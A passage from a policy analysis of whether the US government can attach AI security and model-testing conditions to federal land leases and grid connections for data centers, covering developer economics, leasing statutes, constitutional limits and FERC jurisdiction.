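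The evidence comes partly from CAISI, so the Department doesn't have to take the developer's word that access was adequate. The five-day rule protects the developer if the agency is too short-staffed to answer. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the weights, and it changes if any weight changes. It lets the Department confirm, without seeing the weights, that CAISI tested the model the company went on to use. Developers often compress models to run them more cheaply, and this also changes the code. A full version of the clause would therefore need a way to register compressed copies.

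The landlord can impose the consequence by itself. It is much less drastic than ending the lease on a $30 billion site, and it stops when the developer fixes the problem.

The clause still sets no pass mark, so a developer could submit a model, get an alarming result and release it on day 31. An inspector can recompute the fingerprint of a model copy on site, but needs the developer's permission to enter a private data center.

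## When would a developer accept the conditions?

A developer will accept the conditions if the time saved by faster access is worth more than the cost of meeting them. The time saved is measured against the developer's best alternative. A grid connection in two years saves up to five years for a company that would otherwise wait in Northern Virginia, where the wait can reach seven years, but it saves no time for a company that could have a gas-powered site running in Texas just as soon.

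Written as an inequality, the developer accepts if

*v* × (*A* − *G* − *d*) + *B* > *C*

- *A* is the number of months until the site has power under the best alternative.
- *G* is the number of months under the government's offer, allowing for the chance that it runs late or falls through.
- *d* is the number of months the duties add.
- *v* is the value of one month.
- *B* is anything else the developer gains, such as a cheap loan or new customers.
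- *C* is the cost of the duties over the life of the site, in today's money.

Duties can cause delays as well as cost money, so they affect both sides. A lease that requires a new clean power plant before the data center opens adds directly to *d*. A 30-day wait for model testing usually costs much less than a month without power, because the chips can do other work during the wait.

### What a year of delay costs

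IFP estimated in 2025 that a chip's yearly power bill was about 5% of its yearly capital cost. Newer figures raise that share. Epoch AI models a site with one gigawatt of computing equipment, slightly larger than the hypothetical site described earlier, and puts its total cost at $8.5 billion a year, including the cost of capital. The model's inputs imply this power bill:

1,000 MW × 1.14 (overhead) × 0.71 (average use) × 8,760 hours × $83.40 per MWh ≈ $590 million

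That is 7% of the total, compared with just under 5% in IFP's figures. The server manufacturer Foxconn expects power to be a larger share for Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports its estimates of $1.3 billion a year for power and about six times as much for hardware depreciation, which makes power 14% of the two combined. Much of the gap comes from the price of electricity. Foxconn's bill implies nearly 15 cents per kilowatt-hour even if the site runs at full power all year, while Epoch AI assumes 8.34 cents.

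On either estimate, the hardware still costs far more than the power. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, modeled a 100-megawatt US data center over 12 years and found that a one-year delay would reduce its value by $543 million, while a doubling of electricity prices would reduce it by $441 million.

The table multiplies their delay figures by ten for a one-gigawatt site. The third column spreads each loss over the life of the building, using the factor of 0.13 that Epoch AI applies to construction costs.

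| Delay | Loss in value | Equivalent yearly cost | Share of $8.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $1.8 billion | $0.23 billion | 3% |
| 6 months | $3.5 billion | $0.46 billion | 5% |
| 12 months | $5.4 billion | $0.71 billion | 8% |
| 18 months | $8.8 billion | $1.14 billion | 13% |

A developer who saved a year could break even while spending about $700 million a year on security, which would add 8% to the cost of the site.

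These figures are rough. The losses rise unevenly, for no obvious reason, and work out at $450 million to $600 million a month. They also depend on a high revenue assumption. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume nearly $200 million a month for 100 megawatts, or about $24 billion a year for a gigawatt. Thomas puts the figure at $10 billion to $12 billion in *Bypassing the Grid*, a study by the research company Cleanview. Microsoft's contract with the data center company Nebius supports the lower range, at $17.4 billion over five years for 300 megawatts, or $11.6 billion a year per gigawatt.

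If annual revenue is $11 billion, the cost of a one-year delay depends on whether the developer has already bought its chips. If it hasn't, it loses roughly a year's profit, or $2.5 billion after subtracting $8.5 billion in annual costs. If the chips are aging in a warehouse, it loses the year's revenue and saves only the electricity, for a loss of about $10.4 billion. The second case is realistic, since Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned in November 2025 that the company could end up with chips it had nowhere to plug in.

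### The break-even point

Take the invented $3 billion security bill from the earlier example. The number of months the government must save the developer is then:

| Case | Value of a year | Months needed to cover $3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Lower revenue, chips not yet bought | $2.5 billion | 14 |
| Estimate by Phillips-Robins and colleagues | $5.4 billion | 5 |
| Lower revenue, chips already bought and idle | $10.4 billion | 3.5 |

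Saving six months would be enough for a developer to accept the offer in two of the three cases, and saving three months wouldn't be enough in any. If the security work delays the site by two months, each break-even point rises by two months.

If the computing equipment lasts only three years, Epoch AI's annual cost estimate rises to $13 billion. That is more than the site would earn at the lower revenue, so a developer who had not yet bought chips would gain nothing by opening sooner. A company that trains frontier models might still want to open sooner, because rental prices don't capture all of the benefit to it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that earlier computing power leads to better models, which attract customers and help build the next generation.

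Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that governments would have considerable bargaining power if they could shorten approval times. They suggest conditions on clean energy, grid investment and taxes, but the same reasoning applies to security.

There is not yet evidence that federal land programs can save developers time. Construction at Paducah should end at least four and a half years after the Energy Department chose a developer, while Abilene took about 29 months. Some of Paducah's buildings may open earlier, but a company that could match Abilene's pace elsewhere would probably lose time by waiting for the full campus. The companies that bid at Oak Ridge have gained nothing from their bids so far. A developer who considers this, and the fact that Biden's order lasted six months, will add some months to *G* before comparing offers.

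### Building on private land

Private land is the obvious alternative to federal land, and its price hardly matters. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite estimates that computing equipment accounts for 70% to 80% of the capital cost of an AI data center. Land is a small part of the rest.

Federal land is valuable to a developer mainly because building there avoids some approvals, such as local zoning. Anthropic wanted it as an option alongside private land where it would make permitting easier. A developer generally needs every approval except the grid connection before it can start building. Anthropic expected construction to take up to two years, so a site opening in 2028 would need its permits by 2026. In a county that welcomes data centers, a developer could get zoning approval quickly and would have little reason to accept a federal lease with extra duties.

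Developers who build on private land can still struggle to get power from the grid. In Texas, developers had requested connections for about 226 gigawatts of large loads by November 2025, nearly four times the total at the end of 2024. A utility in Ohio refused all new data center agreements from March 2023 to July 2025. IFP described developers in Oregon who planned to convert an old tile factory and assumed power would be easy to get. When the local utility wanted an extensive study first, they decided to build their own power supply.

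### On-site power

Many developers now plan to do the same. Thomas counted 59 US projects that would generate their own power, with a total capacity of about 90 gigawatts. That is more than a quarter of all planned data center capacity in the country, and developers announced over 90% of it after the start of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed leases for more than 10 gigawatts of this capacity.

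Most of the on-site power that data center developers have planned doesn't exist yet. About 2 gigawatts was running in mid-2026, and 60% of the total consisted of announcements and early plans. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reported that BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, found a similar gap worldwide, with 2 gigawatts of on-site gas power operating and 114 gigawatts planned. Fermi America described its huge Texas project as under construction, but because the project had no tenant, satellite images showed no noticeable work there for months. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* forecasts that about 3 gigawatts will be running by the end of 2026 and between 5 and 13 gigawatts a year later.

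On-site power can be set up very quickly. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI brought in gas generators on trailers and had its first chips running in Memphis after about four months. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a developer typically needs one to two years to obtain the equipment, which still lets it open at least a year earlier than if it waited for the grid. They regard on-site gas as a temporary source of power until the grid connection is ready, because it costs more than grid power in most places and is hard to run reliably at the scale of several gigawatts.

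Gas turbine prices have risen by 50%, according to *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%* (Ehsan, 2026), but this should deter few developers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a doubling of prices would add $168 million per 100 megawatts. A 50% rise therefore adds about $0.8 billion for a one-gigawatt site, which is less than two months of delay would cost. Crusoe, the company building the Abilene site, paid $1.25 billion for 1.21 gigawatts of turbines from Boom Supersonic, which is developing a passenger jet and had never sold power equipment.

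The larger obstacle is the wait for new gas turbines. GE Vernova's backlog grew by 16 gigawatts in the second quarter of 2026, and the company was taking reservations for delivery in 2031, according to Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*. Siemens Energy had nearly 70 gigawatts on order and lead times of three years or more, according to Penrod (2026), in *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put lead times at six years. EconoTimes' *Data Center Developers Seek Used Turbines as Orders Outstrip Capacity* (2026) describes buyers turning to secondhand machines. The wait may not shorten soon, since Siemens Energy's executives think high demand could last through 2035, according to Penrod (2026), in *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*.

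Smaller turbines and piston engines are easier to get than the large, efficient turbines that utilities buy. Fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it, are another option, but none of the four sites running on their own power in mid-2026 relied on them. A developer that leaves the grid still needs permission from a state. The biggest fuel-cell project, a 2.45-gigawatt plant for OpenAI and Oracle in New Mexico, will probably miss its 2027 target because the state blocked its supply pipeline. Nebius has struggled to get an air permit for a 400-megawatt gas plant in New Jersey, and most of the computing capacity it promised Microsoft depends on that plant.

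The turbine shortage makes the government's offer more valuable to a company that has no turbines on order, because *A* might now be four or five years. But Paducah's plan includes 2 gigawatts of new gas plants, so the same shortage could delay federal sites. The government could avoid that delay by moving its own projects up the queue, as IFP proposed for Special Compute Zones.

### Another state or another country

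Five states account for 83% of planned on-site power capacity. Texas leads, with plentiful gas and permissive rules. Ohio approves on-site power plants in 45 days without a public hearing. In Wyoming, some developers build in existing industrial parks to avoid an 18-month state review. Competition between states therefore limits what any one of them can ask of developers.

Taxes can matter nearly as much as speed. By the Carnegie figures, losing the typical state tax incentives would cost a one-gigawatt site about $3.4 billion, roughly as much as a six-month delay. A federal site in a state without such incentives would have to save about six months before the developer gained anything.

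Moving abroad offers a smaller gain in speed. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a project takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in a favorable US state such as Texas, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. They find that a data center in the Emirates would be worth about $3.5 billion more per gigawatt than one in the United States, a difference of 3.5%.

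That estimate leaves out the war with Iran. If the war delayed projects by six months and raised insurance and shipping costs, the advantage would become a 1.7% disadvantage. A long war would increase it to 7.8%. Iran has also publicly threatened OpenAI's data center in Abu Dhabi.

Developers going abroad also face US controls on chip exports, and IFP argues that theft is more likely to succeed outside the United States. These drawbacks help explain why the United States still hosted about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in 2025, even though other countries offered cheap power and capital. But that lead is sensitive to delay. In the Carnegie model, adding a year to US timelines would drop the United States from second to fifth of ten countries. Security duties would drive few projects overseas if they only added costs, but might drive away many if they delayed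 construction by a year.

### Who stays outside

The companies most willing to sign may be the ones that need the duties least. Suppose the government offers two developers a six-month time saving worth $3.5 billion to each. The first already has most of the required defenses and would spend another $1 billion to comply. The second has neglected security and would have to spend $4 billion. The first would sign and make a modest improvement, while the second would turn the offer down and its models would remain easy to steal.

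The government could make a better offer. The second developer would sign for a saving of about eight months, if the government could deliver it. The government could also lower the requirements, but then the agreement would provide less protection.

No realistic offer would attract a company that already has its own power. In mid-2026 xAI had 1,498 megawatts of on-site generation, about three-quarters of the on-site capacity operating at US data centers. It had built one of the world's largest AI data centers without waiting for the grid, so faster grid power would have been of little use to it at that site. Developers that accepted the conditions would still face rivals like this with the cost advantage that IFP wanted to remove.

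Whether a developer signs depends on how badly it needs power as well as how careful it is. A company with poor security might accept because it has no turbines on order, while a careful company might decline because it has a good private site. As the turbine queue grows, the government's offer should attract more developers, careful or not. But a company with several data centers could sign for one and keep its most sensitive work at the others, so a signature alone doesn't show that the duties cover the models that matter.

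### Can security pay for itself?

One reply to this problem is that security brings in customers, so even a company with good alternatives has a reason to sign. Banks and hospitals want assurance that their data is safe, and the military won't put secret work on an unprotected server. The income from these customers is part of *B* in the inequality.

A developer wouldn't need many extra customers to recover the cost of security. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 5% rise in revenue would increase a data center's value by about 8.5%. A one-gigawatt site is worth about $100 billion in their model, so spending $3 billion on security would pay for itself if it raised revenue by a little under 2%. At the lower revenue of $11 billion a year, the rise would have to be about 3.5%.

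Customers pay to protect their own data, but the public needs the model weights protected. Access controls and staff screening help with both. But a bank loses little if a foreign government copies the model it rents, so it has no reason to pay extra for the most expensive defenses against that. If customers did pay enough to cover those defenses, companies would already have a commercial reason to build them, and the government wouldn't need to offer faster power in exchange.

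Government customers are different because an agency can use its purchasing contracts to require developers to protect their model weights. That requirement could apply to a company like xAI, wherever it builds and however it gets its power, if it wants the government's business.

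## May a federal agency write AI safety terms into a land lease?

A federal agency can put a duty into a lease only if a statute allows it. The Defense and Energy Departments can probably require tenants to protect model weights or submit models for testing, as long as they tie the duty to national security. The Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which manages much of the federal land in the West, probably can't. It may not even have the power to approve data centers the way it has been.

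Agencies have a stronger legal basis for setting safety terms when they buy computing than when they lease land. Doran and colleagues explain that procurement regulations govern computing purchases and often add security terms to the contract. Those regulations do not cover an ordinary ground lease, so the agency has to rely on the statute that lets it lease the land.

### The leasing statutes

One of the Energy Department's two leasing authorities, section 161g of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, lets it lease property acquired for atomic energy purposes. Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power* cites the section as authority for the department's AI sites. The section doesn't list what tenants may do with the land or what terms a lease may contain. The department could argue that this lets the secretary decide the terms. A tenant could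 reply that lease terms should relate to nuclear energy and weapons because the act deals with those subjects.

On that narrower reading, the department could still test whether a model helps people design nuclear weapons, because the act already restricts weapon design information. It would have more trouble justifying a similar test for biological weapons. But a tenant who objected that such a test has nothing to do with atomic energy would cast doubt on its own lease, because the same is true of a data center.

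The second statute, the Hall Amendment of 1993, covers land the department doesn't need at facilities that are closing or changing use. It applies at Paducah, where uranium enrichment ended in 2013. It lets the secretary set terms that promote national security or the public interest, and a requirement to protect model weights from foreign spies easily qualifies.

The military leases land under 10 U.S.C. 2667, which similarly requires terms that promote the national defense or the public interest. Perkins Coie's *Siting and Powering Data Centers on Federal Lands* (2025) notes that leases typically run for less than five years unless the secretary finds that a longer term is in the public interest. The Army has offered terms of 25 and 50 years, so it has to make that finding anyway, and it could cite a tenant's security duties to support it.

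The Federal Land Policy and Management Act of 1976 lets the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) attach terms to a right-of-way to protect the environment, federal property, and people's lives and property. BLM may also set terms to protect the public interest, but only in the land itself or adjacent land. The act clearly allows a term requiring the protection of desert tortoises. BLM could argue that testing AI models for dangerous abilities protects lives, but a court would probably read the act's protection of lives as covering only dangers from the use of the land.

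| Statute | Land covered | Terms allowed | Can it support AI duties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Atomic Energy Act, section 161g** | Energy Department land acquired for atomic energy purposes | Not specified | Probably, with the best case for nuclear risks |
| **Hall Amendment** | Unneeded land at Energy Department sites that are closing or changing use | Those that promote national security or the public interest | Probably, if tied to national security |
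| **10 U.S.C. 2667** | Military land that is not excess property | Those that promote the national defense or the public interest | Probably, if tied to national defense |
| **FLPMA right-of-way** | BLM land | Those that protect the environment, lives, property and the public interest in the land | Doubtful |

Judges may read limits into a broad phrase like "the public interest." In 2021 President Biden required federal contractors to have their workers vaccinated against COVID-19, relying on a statute about economical and efficient purchasing. Three federal appeals courts ruled against the requirement, largely because they thought a purchasing statute did not give the president power over public health. A fourth disagreed, but later withdrew its decision because Biden had ended the requirement.

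Two of the leasing statutes name national security or defense, so a duty to protect model weights is more closely related to leasing law than vaccination was to purchasing. A duty to study how a model affects employment would rest only on the public interest, and a tenant could compare it to the vaccine rule.

### A solar farm becomes a data center

The first data center BLM approved is on federal land within the limits of Boulder City, on the edge of the Mojave Desert. Townsite Solar 2, a Houston company, held a 2023 right-of-way to build a 19-megawatt solar project there, according to a letter from Representative Dina Titus of Nevada.

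The company had also wanted to build a data center on city-owned land. The Boulder City Review article *Judge halts construction of embattled Boulder City data center on public land* reports that the company sought federal permits privately while publicly asking residents to support a city lease. The city voted against the project on its land, according to Groetzinger (2026) in *Is the Trump administration illegally authorizing data centers on public land?*, an article for the conservation group Center for Western Priorities.

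On June 26, 2026, the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) amended the solar right-of-way to allow a data center instead. BLM's *Approved Decision of Townsite Data Center* gives its size as 88.5 acres and cites Trump's permitting order. The data center would draw up to 167 megawatts, more than all of Boulder City uses, according to Our Public Lands and Waters' *Bureau of Land Management Approves First-Ever AI Data Center on Public Lands* (2026). At about 230,000 GPUs per gigawatt, that would power about 38,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips.

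BLM took no public comments and prepared no new environmental study. It used a checklist to decide that its 2023 study of the solar farm was adequate for the data center. It reasoned that the two projects were "substantially the same" because their acreage, boundaries and construction time were similar.

Boulder City's council voted unanimously to appeal (Solis, 2026, *Boulder City Council seeks to stop data center on BLM land*). The city filed its appeal on July 23, and the Center for Biological Diversity and the Sierra Club filed theirs a few days later. The appeals went to the Interior Board of Land Appeals, a panel of administrative judges within the Interior Department.

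On September 1 the board froze the approval while it considered the appeals. It found that the opponents would probably win, because a data center differs from a solar farm in its design, function, energy use and environmental effects. The law firm Beatty Wozniak's *Federal Government Stays First Data Center Project on Federal Lands* (2026) reports that BLM had said both projects would take "12 to 18 months" to build. That range obscured the difference between them, since the solar farm would have taken 12 months and the data center 18.

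The board treated the developer's financial losses as a temporary delay and gave them little weight. Beatty Wozniak advises developers to allow 12 to 24 months for such appeals. Based on the Carnegie estimate, a one-year delay would reduce the value of a data center this size by about $900 million. A developer might therefore gain more from a slower approval that survives an appeal than from a fast one.

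Weeks after the freeze, BLM asked a judge to set aside the approval so it could reconsider the application, according to Groetzinger. The project was still in dispute on December 2, when WTXL published *First-ever data center proposed on US public land tests oversight rules* (2026).

### Can a right-of-way cover a data center?

The September freeze concerned only the environmental review, so BLM could do a proper study and approve the project again. The opponents could then argue that no study would be enough because a right-of-way can't cover a data center.

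FLPMA's list of uses for rights-of-way includes water systems, pipelines, electricity generation and transmission, communications, roads and railroads, but not data centers. BLM would probably have to rely on a catch-all for other "systems or facilities which are in the public interest". Groetzinger argues that a data center mainly benefits private industry, and that no court has applied the catch-all to this kind of project. Boulder City also argues that data centers don't fit the act's objectives for rights-of-way, according to Utah Public Radio's *This Nevada city is appealing a federally-approved data center* (2026).

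Private profit alone is a weak objection to granting a data center a right-of-way, because companies build pipelines for profit too. A right-of-way can also cover a large site. BLM often authorizes whole wind and solar farms this way, as the Congressional Research Service's *Energy Production on Federal Lands* explains. A developer might also call a data center a communications system. The Townsite plan, quoted in the appeal by the Center for Biological Diversity (2026), describes equipment to "store, manage, process, and disseminate" data.

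A better argument against BLM is that the catch-all covers only facilities that require a right-of-way across public land. A pipeline may have to cross public land to reach its customers, but a data center can be built on private land. The board has not ruled on this point.

BLM could instead lease the land under section 302 of the same act, which allows leases for commercial uses. It has used such leases and permits for marinas, farms and equipment yards. A lease would suit a data center better than a right-of-way would. It might also leave more room for AI duties, because section 302 doesn't limit the terms as closely as the right-of-way provisions do. But BLM would still be using a land-management statute to regulate AI models.

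On October 16 the Center for Western Priorities counted 35 active data center cases on BLM land, 29 of them listed as pending, according to EconoTimes' *Group Counts 35 Data Center Cases on U.S. Public Land* (2026). The cases cover more than 24,000 acres in six states. Seventeen appeared to be applications for data center campuses, and 13 were for roads, pipelines and other supporting infrastructure. The group couldn't classify the other five.

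The acreage is approximate because some cases overlap and the total includes an estimate of more than 9,000 acres for Project Beehive, a proposal for which BLM records no acreage. The count may also miss cases, because BLM has no separate category for data centers. One developer, Clearway Energy, asked in April to replace a planned Nevada solar project with a data center and a gas plant, then withdrew in July, according to the Center for Western Priorities.

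Congress could remove most doubts about an agency's power to impose AI duties by passing a data center leasing law that lists the duties a lease must contain. The AI Now Institute points out that the Constitution's Property Clause gives Congress full authority over federal land. Congress passed a leasing law for geothermal energy in 1970, after years of uncertainty about how to classify underground steam.

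### Landlord or regulator?

Even with a clear statute, an agency has to respect the Constitution, but it has more freedom as a landlord than as a regulator. No company has a right to lease an Army base, so the Army can turn tenants away or ask for terms it couldn't impose on a company's private land.

In cases about state purchasing, the Supreme Court has distinguished between a state acting as a regulator and a state acting as a buyer or owner. In 1986 it ruled against Wisconsin, which had refused to buy from companies that repeatedly broke federal labor law. The Court found that Wisconsin was trying to punish the companies rather than get a better deal. In 1993 it let a Massachusetts agency require a labor agreement on a harbor cleanup, because the agency owned the project and wanted it finished without strikes. Both cases were about whether federal labor law overrode a state's decision,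 so they don't directly control federal leases, but a judge might reason similarly about one.

A lease term requiring servers on an Army base to be kept behind a locked door is plainly the kind of rule a landlord sets. It is less clear whether the same is true of a term requiring the company to test models it trains on the base. The Army has an interest in how its land is used, but the danger from a model has little to do with where the company trained it. If the lease required the company to test every model it trained, on the base or elsewhere, the Army would be regulating the company rather than acting as its landlord.

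The sample lease clause given earlier covers models trained at the site, even after the developer moves them elsewhere. This scope is easier to defend than a duty on all the developer's models, because every model covered was trained on federal land.

### Unconstitutional conditions

Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, the government generally may not require someone to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit, even if the deal is voluntary and the government could have refused the benefit altogether. An agency could decline to lease land to an AI company, but it couldn't offer the land on condition that the company stop criticizing the president.

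Property rights are the rights most likely to matter for model testing. A company could argue that the government takes its trade secrets by demanding access to an unreleased model. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court heard a similar complaint about a law that required pesticide makers to submit trade secrets to the government before selling their products. The Court held that a company that submitted its data knowing the government might disclose them had accepted that risk in exchange for permission to sell. In 2015 the Court refused to extend this reasoning to raisin growers, because selling raisins is not a special benefit from the government. A lease on federal land surely is such a benefit, so a testing duty with clear terms would probably survive a legal challenge, especially if the testers had to keep the model secret.

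Disclosure duties can also raise free-speech problems. A confidential report on how many chips a site has is much like the reports that companies already file with regulators. A duty to publish a company's views on how dangerous its models are would be more vulnerable to a legal challenge. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined hate speech and misinformation, because the law probably compelled them to speak on controversial subjects.

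It also matters whether a condition reaches beyond the lease. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV abroad had to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government could decide what its money paid for, but it couldn't use the money to control what the groups said outside the program. A lease could require a safety test for models trained on site, but it probably couldn't require the tenant to support the administration's AI policy.

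Permits for private land are less useful for imposing AI duties, because the owner already has a right to the land. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), California would let a couple replace their beach house only if they let the public cross their beach. The Supreme Court rejected the demand because it had too little to do with the harm the state said the new house would cause. A wetlands permit that required access to an AI model would face the same objection, and the Clean Water Act does not appear to give the Army Corps of Engineers the power to demand that access.

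### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, used its leverage to demand fewer restrictions from Anthropic, whose terms barred it from using Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Supporters of access conditions usually imagine the government demanding more safety from AI companies.

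The department had worked under those terms without treating them as a security risk. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two, arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law wasn't written with AI surveillance in mind.

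On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic had proposed using that act, as a last resort, to make utilities connect AI data centers.

Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company. Anthropic was formally designated a supply-chain risk on March 3. The department said that no vendor should have a veto over its operations, and that it could not trust Anthropic to protect the integrity of its models.

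Anthropic sued in two courts, under different statutes, and got different results. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (August 27, 2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process. AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* explains that to prove retaliation, a company has to show that its protected speech was a substantial or motivating reason for the harm. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The judge accepted that the department could choose its own AI vendor, but ruled that it had no authority to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic.

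On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted 2–1 to uphold a separate decision to exclude Claude from the department's supply chain under a 2018 law. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a national-security risk and held that the exclusion didn't violate the Constitution, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

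The two rulings can coexist because they concern different orders, but the judges clearly disagreed about how far to trust the department. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the trade group CCIA, argues that the appeals court's ruling broadens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

The dispute was about buying AI, but it supports the worry that agencies could use land leases for purposes other than safety. If judges defer to a defense secretary who says a tenant must protect its model weights, they may also defer to one who says a tenant must drop its limits on military use. A landlord's leverage can also grow over time, because a company can't easily walk away after it has spent $30 billion on a data center. Under the Oak Ridge terms, the Energy Department could have ordered a company off the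 project with no appeal, so it could have pressured an AI company that wasn't its tenant.

A lease could reduce this risk by listing the tenant's AI duties at the start and barring the agency from demanding changes to the limits a company places on the use of its models. The agency would still need a way to update the safety tests as models improve. The lease could let it adopt new tests from a named outside standard, which would give it less room to invent its own demands.

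## Can federal regulators make grid connection depend on AI safety?

Under current law, FERC probably couldn't delay a data center's grid connection on the grounds that the AI company using the site refuses to have its models tested. FERC controls part of the connection process, but it can use that control only for the purposes of electricity law. It could probably require data centers to protect the equipment that manages their power from hackers, and perhaps to give advance notice of large training runs, because both affect the grid. The government has more freedom where it sells the electricity itself, as it does through the Tennessee Valley Authority.

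### Where federal authority stops

In 1927 the Supreme Court held that Rhode Island could not regulate the price of electricity that one of its utilities sold to a utility in Massachusetts. No federal agency had that authority either, so Congress passed the Federal Power Act in 1935. The act puts interstate transmission and wholesale sales (sales to a buyer that will resell the electricity) under federal regulation and leaves retail sales and local distribution to the states.

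FERC applied this division to large loads in its June 2026 order on PJM. *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (Wilson and Li, 2026) describes how regulators made this division before then.

| Matter | Who regulates it |
|---|---|
| Rates and terms for interstate transmission | FERC |
| Wholesale power sales | FERC |
| Connecting a power plant to the interstate grid | FERC |
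| Studying whether the interstate grid can serve a new large load | FERC |
| Selling power to the data center, and deciding who may sell it | States |
| Siting the data center and its power plants | States |
| Physically connecting the data center | Historically states, now in dispute |

A gigawatt data center connects to high-voltage lines that FERC regulates, but it buys electricity as a final customer. State regulators have long overseen factories and refineries that do the same, while a power plant on the same line follows federal rules. If a data center is built beside a power plant and the two share a connection, the project falls under both state and federal regulators.

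Most of Texas has its own grid, with few links to the rest of the country. Wholesale power sales on that grid don't count as interstate commerce, so FERC can't use its rate powers to set terms for a site like Abilene.

### One proposal, six orders

On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright proposed that FERC write national rules for connecting loads of 20 megawatts or more to the grid. Customers would pay standard deposits and the full cost of any grid upgrades they needed, and engineers would study the loads together with new power plants.

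Wright argued that connecting a large load is part of transmission service, just as connecting a power plant is, and that it directly affects wholesale rates. State regulators objected that FERC would be intruding on their jurisdiction. Nearly 175 parties sent FERC more than 3,500 pages of comments, according to the law firm White & Case's alert *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*.

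The law that let Wright make this proposal leaves the decision to FERC's commissioners. In January 2018, the commission unanimously rejected an earlier secretary's plan to support coal and nuclear plants. A future secretary could propose AI safety duties in the same way, but couldn't make FERC adopt them.

While the proposal was pending, FERC addressed data centers beside power plants in PJM. Suppose a one-gigawatt data center sits next to a one-gigawatt nuclear plant. On most days it takes nothing from the grid, but if the reactor shuts down, it may need the full gigawatt. PJM's rules were unclear about how much transmission service such a site had to buy. FERC's *Order On Show Cause Proceeding* (2025), issued on December 18, required PJM to offer new options. A data center could reserve only the amount it expected to draw, or take interruptible service while the grid owner built upgrades.

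Foley's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* explains that interruptible service lets a data center start sooner. FERC therefore already lets developers get earlier grid access by promising to use less electricity when the grid is short of power, although this promise does not concern AI safety. In June 2026 FERC approved certain rates and terms for the new services, according to Troutman Energy Report (2026).

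On June 18, 2026, FERC answered Wright's proposal with six orders, one for each grid operator under its authority. Each operator had to justify its rules for large loads or propose better ones. FERC raised the threshold to 50 megawatts and wanted studies to take 60 to 90 days. It also wanted customers requesting service for data centers to commit money toward grid upgrades, so that other customers wouldn't have to pay for them if a data center never opened.

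### Why FERC avoided a national rule

A national rule on connecting loads would have required FERC to claim a power that states had traditionally exercised, and a court that disagreed could have struck down the whole rule. The six orders instead concern tariffs, the published rates and terms that FERC already regulates. FERC said its authority covered studies of transmission service for large loads, because those studies determine which upgrades go into transmission rates. It did not decide how far its authority extends over other parts of the connection process.

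Wilson and Li think this choice makes the orders more likely to survive challenges from states. It also lets regions keep different systems. For example, the Southwest Power Pool already had a fast study process for large loads, while California's grid operator has no formal application process for transmission service.

The choice has drawbacks. The six operators and their members serve nearly two-thirds of the country's electricity load, so the orders leave out more than a third. White & Case also questions whether comments on a national proposal are enough evidence for findings against individual grid operators. FERC kept the national proceeding open and could return to it. *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026) reports that Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate the solutions if the grid operators didn't fix the problems. He called this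 "a statement of duty" and not a threat.

The grid operators had to answer by August 17 but could ask for up to 90 more days to prepare tariff changes. Patel (2026) reports in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* that five of them filed proposals in November. The filings arrived on November 16, the first working day after a full 90-day extension would have ended, so most of the operators probably used one. Howland reports that, besides PJM's plan for a single one-year review, the proposals dealt with flexible demand, data centers that bring their own generating capacity, and clearer information about costs.

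By then FERC had rejected most of PJM's separate plan to curtail large loads. Its October 9 ruling accepted only PJM's definition of a large load and a registry of such loads (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Practice*, 2026). The ruling left curtailment largely to the states, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026).

### Two tests for an AI duty

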